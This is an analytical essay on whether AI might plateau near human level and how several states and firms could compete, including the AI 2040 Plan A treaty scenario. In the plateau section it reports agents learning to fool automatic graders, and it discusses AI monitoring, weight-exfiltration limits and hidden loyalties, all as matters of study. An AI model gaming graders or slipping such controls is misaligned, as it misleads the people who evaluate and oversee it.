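# Multipolar outcomes after human-level AI: how states and corporations could acquire comparable systems and compete

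## What the scenario says and which questions decide it

In a multipolar outcome after human-level AI, several governments and several large firms each run AI that can do a skilled person's mental work, and nobody has a system far beyond that. A finance ministry could have AI economists work on a tax reform, and the ministry across the border could have equally good ones work on its response. A drug company could assign ten thousand AI chemists to a molecule, and so could its competitor, if it could pay for the machines. The best systems would improve little from year to year. Rivals would differ mainly in how many systems they could afford to run and in how well their economies and armed forces used the output.

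Nobody has shown that this future is likely. It is easy to misjudge because writers use the same words for very different machines, and how they define those words affects the advice they give. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran on how the US government should respond to newly developed artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

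### What "human-level" covers

Human-level AI here means AI about as able as skilled people, up to top experts, across most mental work. AGI is the more common term, but its definition varies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, sets it at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, use it for "human-level or superhuman-level cognition", which combines the two cases that are most important to keep separate here.

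Superintelligence is the higher of the two. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word familiar, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues use a more demanding definition, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. A system that only matched human experts across the board would fall between their two definitions, though they concede that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Forecasters who expect the same capabilities can therefore disagree about whether to call them superintelligence.

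*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a paper on how AI could change firms and wages, defines "minimal AGI" and superintelligence geometrically. Each person is a point whose coordinates are their scores in every domain of work. The convex hull of these points, which is the region formed by their weighted averages, contains exactly the mean abilities that a firm staffed only by humans can attain. An AI inside the region is minimal AGI, and an AI that dominates the whole region is superintelligent. An AI that beats every mathematician but cannot run a building site is neither, because it lies outside the region without dominating it.

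Real systems look like that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the frontier as jagged, and gives the example of 2024 models that solved complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The strongest abilities have since improved a good deal. Genewein and colleagues list AI feats that include a finite-time blow-up proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. "Stopping near human level" therefore has to allow for some tasks at which AI surpasses people. It means that across most mental work the best systems stay within the range of top experts, and that the exceptions don't spread to nearly all of it.

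### A ceiling on ability is not a ceiling on quantity

Compute means the chips, data centres and power available to train or run AI. Training produces a model, and inference is running the trained model to do work. The distinction matters a lot during a plateau, a period of years when the best systems gain little general ability. Owners can copy AI software exactly, including its memories, and run it faster on better machines. If one copy can do an accountant's job, the number of AI accountants a country can run depends on how much compute it can spare for inference.

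That number could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. If that rate held, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization" and expect some degree of it even if the most capable models stop improving. They also explain why costs might fall less than this. Much useful work may need larger models, and in contests such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use far more of it. This second effect would be stronger for armed rivals than for most other users.

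Large numbers of copies also make the human-level ceiling harder to define. A million expert-level copies that cooperated well might meet DeepMind's bar for superintelligence even though no single copy did, which is partly why Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near human level once collectives are counted. How well machines work together is a separate measurement from how well one works alone, and *Organizing Intelligence* calls AI "supercooperative" if its average output rises without bound as an AI-only firm grows. The scenario is clearest when stated in terms of individual systems, with the power of large groups left as an open question.

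### One power at the top, or several

Much of the vocabulary for the political half of the scenario comes from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), which defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The definition doesn't require superintelligence. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone had reason to follow and enforce. All of these would be able to solve global coordination problems. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

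His 2014 book added the usual route to one, a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarizes this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. Several states could devastate the others with nuclear weapons, but none of them can give the others orders. Grace adds that all the copies of one AI could together produce more than the whole of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled different copies.

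A multipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which several actors hold advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines it more loosely as any outcome in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That definition would include a six-month stand-off, though how long the situation lasts matters a great deal to anyone planning for it.

### Hanson's economy of emulated minds

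The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed picture of a competitive world with AI of roughly human ability in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it, an emulation or "em", on a computer. He also supposes that nobody understands the brain well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks to it. Owners can copy ems and speed them up, but they can't make them much cleverer.

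Most of Hanson's results follow from copying. An employer who needs another engineer copies a good one, so the supply of labour expands until wages fall almost to the cost of keeping an em running. Once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks exist, he puts nearly all wages within about a factor of four of the rent on hardware and utilities. Growth speeds up because factories can turn out workers as fast as machines. He estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, based on how long today's factories take to duplicate their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates. A typical em runs at a thousand times human speed. Humans lose their jobs, though as a group they get richer. Firms, a few dense city-states and "clans" (each clan is all the copies of one person) compete with one another. No world government controls the copying. Hanson allows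 that strong global coordination could restrict it, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage.

The book works out the consequences of its premise and doesn't try to show that the premise is probable. Hanson assumes cheap emulations, competitive markets and light regulation, then applies standard economics and physics. He also assumes that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which now looks wrong because other AI is already proving theorems and emulations don't exist yet. His argument about copying doesn't depend on this assumption, since it applies to any worker that its owner can duplicate cheaply.

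### What changes when ability stops

Unlike Hanson, most writers on rivalry over advanced AI have superintelligence in view, either several superintelligent systems or a race to build the first. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes a multipolar world of many AI systems with comparable capability, built in different countries for different purposes, but he reaches it by way of a race towards superintelligent AI. Only some of his reasoning carries over to a world where AI ability stops near the human level.

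A plateau at human level weakens the argument about decisive leads most. Bostrom argues that a project wins such a lead if the gap between it and its rivals grows wide enough, and that a fast climb from human level to superintelligence widens the gap. A rival that starts the climb a little later may still be far inferior when the leader finishes. Without the climb, a project can't win a decisive lead this way. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's summary, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A jump of that size is harder to imagine if AI plateaus. A project could still gain an advantage from more compute, quicker deployment (putting AI to use across an economy or an armed force) or sabotage, and whether such advantages compound is a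 separate dispute.

Bostrom's worry about digital workers applies fully to human-level AI, because it requires only workers as good as people. He argues that independent owners would keep adding digital workers until one more cost as much as it earned, and that a country that passed laws to protect them would see the work move elsewhere. His worry about weapons applies in part. He fears that some future technology, possibly one invented by superintelligent AIs, will favour attack over defence. Human-level researchers might reach such inventions late or never. But his own example is a cheap engineered microbe that is very expensive to guard against, and it isn't obvious that making one would take more than a large number of good biologists.

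Bostrom treats the AIs themselves as the competitors, comparing them to the stronger states of 17th-century Europe and human populations to the small principalities that sought safety beside a winner. If ability stops near the human level, it seems more natural to treat governments and firms as the competitors and AI as their workforce, for as long as they can control it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes this approach. It follows the United States and China through four phases, in the last of which both have AGI, and argues that having it would not automatically bring dominance. A state would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cost-effectively than the alternatives.

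### Three claims that can fail separately

The scenario combines three claims: that AI stops near human level, that several actors have it, and that this situation lasts. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, but discussions often conflate them, as if a plateau guaranteed a balance of power or a balance of power were sure to last.

If AI advances beyond human level, several superintelligences with different goals might still check one another indefinitely, with none able to seize control alone or in a coalition. Bostrom describes such a world, though he doubts that the balance would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law.

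AI that never exceeds human level could still lead to a singleton. One government, or a federation of all governments, could use it to watch for challengers and enforce the ban on rival systems. Bostrom thought a singleton might prove "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough to prevent internal challenges.

Hanson's scenario meets every condition except duration. His ems stay near human ability and many competing groups run them, but in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he says that the era "may only last a year or two", and that he doesn't know what may happen next. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would still experience a year or two as a thousand years or more. If superintelligence came next, the ceiling on ability would fail too, so a war that one side won outright would be a clearer example of duration failing alone.

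Scenario writers have begun to treat the first two claims separately. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, sorts its five futures by whether progress is fast or levels off and by whether one actor or several control development. Progress in its "Plateau" scenario stops short of general intelligence, so the scenario is a poor guide to a plateau at human level. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, published by RAND and written by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures that also vary in who holds the technology. RAND's newsletter (2025) contrasts "Cold War 2", in which decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, with "The New '90s", in which centralised development may strengthen the United States while others trail.

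The probability of the whole scenario is the probability of the first claim, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. If each of these were 60%, to pick a number for illustration, the whole scenario would have a probability of about 22%. The probabilities have to be conditional because the claims affect one another. A plateau gives followers a fixed target, which should raise the chance that several of them reach it. Having several close rivals makes a deliberate halt harder because, as Bostrom notes, a developer in a tight race may be unable to pause without giving up its lead.

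An assessor then has seven questions to answer, in this order, because each answer narrows the next:

1. Would AI stop gaining general ability near the human level for technical or economic reasons?
2. If it would not stop by itself, could governments agree to hold it there and check that everyone complied?
3. Which other states and firms could get comparable systems, and how long would the lag be between the leader reaching a level of ability and a follower reaching it?
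4. Would states or corporations control those systems, and which powers would each of them have?
5. What would rivals compete on once their systems were about equally able?
6. Would a lead in compute, money or deployment fade with time, or feed on itself?
7. How could the balance break down, and what would follow if it did?

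## How to judge whether AI would stop near human level

AI would plateau near human level only if something kept general ability from rising for some years, and started doing so while the best systems were within the range of skilled people. Most of the argument is about the first condition, but the second may be harder to satisfy. A shortage of electricity or money could halt progress at any level, so it would be a coincidence if that happened somewhere between an average professional and a top expert. It would be less of a coincidence if the limit came from people, for example because models learn from human writing or because human graders can't reliably recognise work much better than their own.

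### Compute, power and money

Genewein and colleagues break recent AI progress into three growth rates. Each year, the computation chips deliver per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". If spending stayed level, the yearly rise would be about 4.5-fold.

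Infrastructure spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Three more years of 2.5-fold growth would take that past $3 trillion a year, several times any company's current revenue. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that power, capital and the growth of the wider economy may limit compute. They add that algorithms have historically improved alongside growing compute, so a chip shortage could slow algorithmic progress too. How soon these limits take hold depends largely on AI earnings, which help pay for the next round of building.

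The main indicator is the compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. If that growth fell sharply and gains in ability fell with it, the limit would be economic and would last until somebody found the money or electricity. If compute kept growing fourfold a year but ability stopped rising, the limit would be the method, and more money wouldn't help. The second case is possible because the "scaling laws" linking compute to performance are regularities in past data that theory only partly explains, as Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD.

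Another limit, which would not show up in spending figures, is an engineering one. As models grow, chips spend more time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Developers could detect this by comparing the computation a training run achieves with what its chips could do in theory.

### Data and human graders

Hobbs and colleagues put the growth in training data for frontier models at 2.6 times a year since 2010. People don't write that fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. (Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.)

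Developers can already partly make up for a shortage of data by letting a model make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether a proof holds or a program runs. It works less well in biology, where the check may be a slow and noisy laboratory experiment. If data ran short, scores in mathematics and programming would probably keep rising while scores in fields such as medicine or management levelled off.

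Grading becomes even harder once AI is better than the people who grade it. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improving AI. Nobody yet has an easy way to score general ability above the human level, and without a score, developers have no target to train models toward. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), developers write automatic graders for each kind of task, and the agents learn to fool the graders without mastering the tasks. Experts could check for this by grading a sample of the same work blind. If models' gains on automatic graders kept disappearing under expert review, evaluation would be the bottleneck.

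Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a deeper version of the human limit, called the "abstraction barrier". On this hypothesis, AI that learns from human writing can recombine human concepts quickly and at great scale, but can't form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on what scientists knew before Newton. They think such a model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If the hypothesis is right, a single AI might stay near human level while large groups of AIs went beyond it.

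Of the proposed limits, this one gives the best reason to expect AI to stop at human level specifically, but it is also the least tested. AI's recent proofs of open theorems are only weak evidence against it, because a new proof can rely entirely on existing concepts. It would be much stronger evidence if an AI introduced a concept that specialists then found they needed. Researchers could also get much stronger evidence from a smaller version of the Newton experiment, by training a model on text from before a known discovery and checking whether it makes that discovery.

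### Slow experiments

An AI can propose a drug in minutes, but testing it still means waiting for cells to grow. In AI research, the slowest step seems to be the training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. At three months a run, a laboratory that trained each generation from scratch could produce at most four generations a year, however clever its researchers were. Developers can ease this limit by training a model further after the main run, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the run itself, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either could go.

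A laboratory could test whether waiting limits AI progress by recording the share of each project's elapsed time spent waiting. If faster AI researchers pushed that share towards 100% and new generations of AI still arrived no sooner, waiting would be the limit. But a slow step reduces the pace of progress without capping it, so it could cause a plateau lasting years only if the step itself took years, as building a chip factory does.

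### Feedback from AI to AI research

AI could also speed up its own development. As AI improves, it could do more of the research that produces better AI. People usually call this recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how much of the research AI has to do before the term applies.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask when progress would accelerate with no extra researchers or compute. Their basic condition adds up two effects of a 1% improvement in algorithms:

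direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on new discoveries) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The direct effect is how past discoveries change the rate of new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because the easy discoveries come first. The product in brackets is the feedback loop through AI. Growth speeds up by itself if the total is above 1, and slows if the total is below 1 unless somebody adds researchers or compute.

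They apply the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks to measure general ability. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They also say it has been rising, and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

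Chan and colleagues report numbers that look much more favourable to an explosion. They use the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is above 1 when extra research labour more than makes up for discoveries getting harder. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If it stayed there and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. These estimates are consistent with the 9% figure because they apply to a world in which AI has taken over all the research, while the 9% is for the present, when it has taken over some.

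AI progress could plateau near human level if some research tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a range of complementary tasks, so plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. Cheaper AI increases the work done on tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI shrinks the share that needs a human. In the extreme case where research needs every task in fixed proportions, if a tenth of the tasks stayed human-only, moving all the researchers to that tenth could raise output at most tenfold, no matter how many AIs worked on the rest. One sign of a plateau would therefore be research tasks at which AI keeps failing however much compute its owners use on them.

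AI research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can substitute for compute. In its main model the two were strong substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips could compensate with more labour. But this result depends on small experiments being informative. If progress requires experiments near the scale of the largest models, compute could remain a bottleneck even after AI took over the research labour. Only the companies have the data to settle this, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require them to report it, including how they divide research budgets among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

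Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point out that research gets harder. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company with AI systems that do research could run about 20 times as many of them within hours by taking compute from other work, or within weeks by installing more. That seems right for the thinking part of research, but much less so for the experiments.

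A weak feedback loop doesn't by itself imply a plateau. Most of the past decade's progress came from human researchers who had more compute each year and little help from AI. If the loop stays weak, that kind of progress will most likely continue for as long as funding lasts.

### What the companies report about their own research

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work with humans still involved. According to The News International's account of the report, the share of code changes in which AI did roughly three quarters of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of all changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Argon scored above the company's own trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to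 more compute and organisational investment, Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

On November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

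Both statements can be true if AI has made some steps much faster but the remaining steps still limit the overall speed. He also spoke after three more Gemini 4 models had come out, so something may have changed since the report. For now, the October finding deserves more weight because it comes from an assessment of the whole process, while the later statement is an executive's remark about his own products.

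Others at Google have made statements similar to Kavukcuoglu's. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that researchers and models now build the next version together. The article also describes Gladstone AI's interviews with researchers, mostly at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Most of the researchers expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months.

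Anthropic estimates, according to Chan and colleagues, that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share measures how much of the work AI does, and is weak evidence of how fast the research as a whole progresses. A team can hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and finish no sooner if the other three quarters take as long as before. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, agree that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level that would trigger one, though they think newer systems are getting close.

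### Is the human level a natural stopping place?

Where researchers have measured AI against people over several years, it has tended to pass through the human range without slowing down. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI scored only slightly above chance on a test of PhD-level science questions in 2023 and was beating human experts by 2025. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and passed the best humans at all three. Chan and colleagues say that AI could complete only seconds-long research tasks in 2023, but that the best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours to days.

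Some of this evidence is more about tests than jobs, because exam questions include all the information needed to answer them, unlike most work. Even so, the science result suggests that the human range can be quite narrow on the scale along which AI improves. If AI crosses that range in about two years in a typical field, it would stop near human level only if something caused a plateau within those two years.

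The other argument is that many copies, running day and night, could together exceed the human level even if no single copy did. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies can share what they learn almost directly, by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each of them. They also suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so it would not need most of the management layers that slow down large human organisations.

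How much more a group of copies can do than one copy is an open question. Human teams benefit from members who know different things. Copies of one model may share the same blind spots, and today's AI teams gain mostly from working in parallel, with little specialisation. For example, a thousand copies should do very well at searching a large codebase for faults, because the work divides easily, but they may do little better than one copy at a problem that needs a single idea none of them has.

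### The jagged version

AI has already surpassed people in some fields, so it cannot stop at human level in all of them. One example from Genewein and colleagues is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November, and its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

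AI systems still have weaknesses, some of them surprisingly basic. AI agents fail about one attempt in three, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and robots struggle outside orderly settings, though self-driving cars are a notable exception. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some of the company's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Newer models also improve unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

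AI could still reach a jagged plateau, staying far above people in some fields and near or below them in others for years. This claim is weaker than the claim that AI would stop near human level, and much easier to defend. That is a reason for some suspicion, because almost any results would fit it if the fields aren't specified. Anyone who makes this claim should say in advance which kinds of work will stay near or below human level, and for how long.

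The likelihood of a long plateau near human level depends a good deal on whether AI becomes far better than people at AI research. Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate this research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, success is easy to measure, and the companies have unmatched data on how they do it. If AI becomes far better than people at AI research, a shortage of research talent can no longer explain a plateau in other work. The cause would have to be something that more talent can't quickly fix, such as a lack of chips, slow physical experiments, or a government-imposed stop. If AI doesn't get that far ahead in AI research, a long plateau where it is far better than people at some tasks but not others is more plausible.

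### Scenarios and expert dates

Hobbs and colleagues sorted the possible states of AI in 2030 into four classes. They judged that evidence up to October 2025 couldn't rule out any of the four, and they declined to give probabilities.

| Class | What leading AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results and a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks of hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
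| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks of about a month, but with weak continual learning and trouble in complex real-world situations |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above the human level, including setting and revising broad goals; most robots still lag behind people |

None of these scenarios is a plateau at human level. The first is a plateau at roughly the ability of late 2025, which AI has already passed. The last reaches human level, and the OECD team describes separate variants of it for human-level AI and for superintelligence. Both variants describe 2030, so neither shows whether progress would stop afterwards. "Progress continues" comes closest to a jagged plateau, if progress then halted.

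CFG distinguishes fast progress from progress that levels off, but its fast category assumes that automated research drives AI all the way to fully autonomous general agents. This combines two separate questions, how fast AI improves and how far it gets. Automated research might bring AI quickly to human level and then run out of data or chips. That case, the most important one here, fits neither category. CFG's "Plateau" scenario also has the timing wrong. In it, shortages of data and investment have stopped companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026, but investment is actually at a record and models are still improving. Such shortages could still have this effect later.

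Expert forecasts vary widely, partly because they are for different milestones. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier, for AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) in April and May. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

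The AI companies expect to automate their own research much sooner. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 23*, Anthropic says it is on track to fully automate its research as early as the start of 2027, and OpenAI expects a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The dates differ partly because the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone covers every occupation, so a single one that is hard for AI could delay it by a decade. If the companies and the forecasters were both right, AI would do its own research from about 2028 but still be unable to beat a good professional in some occupations nearly twenty years later. That would be a jagged plateau or a very slow climb. More likely, the forecasters doubt the companies' dates. The poll also predates this autumn's results. A late date for reaching a given level is not evidence that AI would stop there.

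### Mistaking a pause for a plateau

Once models get nearly every question on a benchmark right, their scores level off even if the models are still improving. Measures on which scores can still rise a lot are therefore more useful. One is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled about every seven months in the data that Hobbs and colleagues use. Another is the Epoch index. Both are imperfect, but a plateau on them would be stronger evidence that AI had stopped improving.

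A year that seems slow is just as misleading. Negele and colleagues point out that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, was on trend on several widely used benchmarks. Many commentators still found it disappointing, and some declared that AI progress had stalled. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it looked smaller because there had been so many releases in between.

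80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how quickly opinion can change. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", but two months later he called them "alien tools" that were transforming his profession. Rob Wiblin, the programme's host, recorded a video on why many experts had come to expect AGI later than before, but by the time he published it, many of them were changing their minds again.

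Looking at a single company makes the problem worse. Before Gemini 4 Argon, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its lighter Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored the new model at 53 on its index, 23 points higher than Google's previous model above the Flash class. Anyone tracking only Google's largest models would have seen a plateau in August and a sudden jump in September. Averaged over the whole gap, the gain was roughly three points a month, and one of the Flash models had already achieved about half of it.

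If none of the leading developers improved their results for two years on several tests that no model was close to completing, that would be good evidence of a plateau. Nothing like this appears in the record up to December 2026.

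## How governments could hold AI near human level by agreement

If AI would not stop near human level by itself, governments could try to stop it there. They would have to agree on a ceiling, check that nobody exceeded it, and make the penalties for cheating outweigh the gains. The most detailed plan for this is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and AI stays at about the level of top human experts for the last few of those years.

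In its announcement, the group calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors deliberately had the American government in the story make good decisions, but they tried to have other governments behave as they really would. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

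### The bargain and the chips

In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029. The United States leads in models and compute, but its government fears it is losing control of AI and thinks slowing down alone would let China overtake it. China signs because it is behind. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account by a contributor to the scenario, points out that an enforced tie is a good result for a country that expects to lose. For about six months, large-scale AI research stops and data centres only run existing models.

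The two governments then take control of the chips. Only a few firms can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so governments can order these companies to sell to licensed customers and send inspectors to watch. Most existing chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and governments can trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. The chips then go to licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors can enter.

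The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons for inspecting compute: frontier AI requires it, and a large cluster of chips is easier to find than a dataset or an algorithm. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners report, and that there are no unknown ones. Checking the known data centres would require monitoring devices, which Alexander says could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost of less than $10 billion, plus 0.1–1% on the price of each new data centre, which is very little compared with what AI companies already spend on infrastructure. The search for unknown data centres would depend on intelligence services and old sales records, and inspectors could never be sure they had found them all.

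### A ceiling that rises and then stops

Plan A lets AI improve beyond its 2029 level. In the early 2030s the two governments let companies train better models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level Plan A calls "top-expert-dominating AI". This is close to the upper end of human-level AI as defined here.

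They stop there because they don't yet trust the AI. Alexander explains that safety at this level depends mainly on keeping AIs inside guarded data centres and having other AIs watch them. The authors think this would work for human-level systems but not for a superintelligence. Meanwhile, the AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. In the story, they solve it by about 2040. Kokotajlo says the pause could have continued indefinitely if they hadn't.

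The ceiling limits how capable each AI can be, but the number of AIs still grows enormously. Economic output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Governments therefore limit growth as well. Alexander explains that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise ninefold in ten years, and America could overwhelm China. In the scenario, countries may at most double their output each year, and they enforce this limit by issuing tradable compute allowances. They also confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones where all parties can monitor it.

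The growth limit is part of the balance of power because, without it, one country could still become much more powerful than another with equally able AI. Enforcing the limit means inspecting factories and robots as well as data centres, a much larger job than most arms-control treaties have required of governments.

### Open research and many owners

Under Plan A, companies still own their data centres, but they train new models only at special research sites and serve customers from separate sites that run approved models. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, would make public nearly all the code, experiments and records from the research sites. The main exceptions are some training data and the model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. Outsiders could buy compute at the research sites and experiment on the newest models.

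To stop anyone smuggling out the weights, the sites would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. Alexander says that stealing a model over the network would then take decades. That limit allows about 32 terabytes a year, so this is true only if the model takes up hundreds of terabytes or the thief gets a small share of the connection. A small share seems more likely, because under the plan the bandwidth would be auctioned and a copy of everything sent over it would be published.

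Plan A also uses openness to spread power. A company that must publish its discoveries gains little by racing to make them, and its competitors can catch up. Under the plan, several companies in several countries have equally capable AI by the time of the pause, and they compete for customers much as food manufacturers do. Public records would also make it hard for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model. Plan A predicts that the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch will dislike these measures.

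*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to most of what people ask AI to do, in a world where nearly all work runs through AI. The plan allows some services to delete users' requests, but it caps the computing power for guaranteed deletion at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The cap for services without that guarantee is a million times higher. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI.

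### The threat behind the deal

The world keeps building data centres during the deal, so a country that broke the deal could race to superintelligence with far more compute than it had in 2029. Plan A addresses this with "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which America puts its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's forces, and China puts its own in Canada. According to passages of the scenario quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, if the deal dissolved, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them an encrypted "continue" message.

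This is supposed to return everyone to roughly where they stood before the deal. It depends on both sides having exposed their machines on purpose, unlike a threat to sabotage a rival's AI without a treaty.

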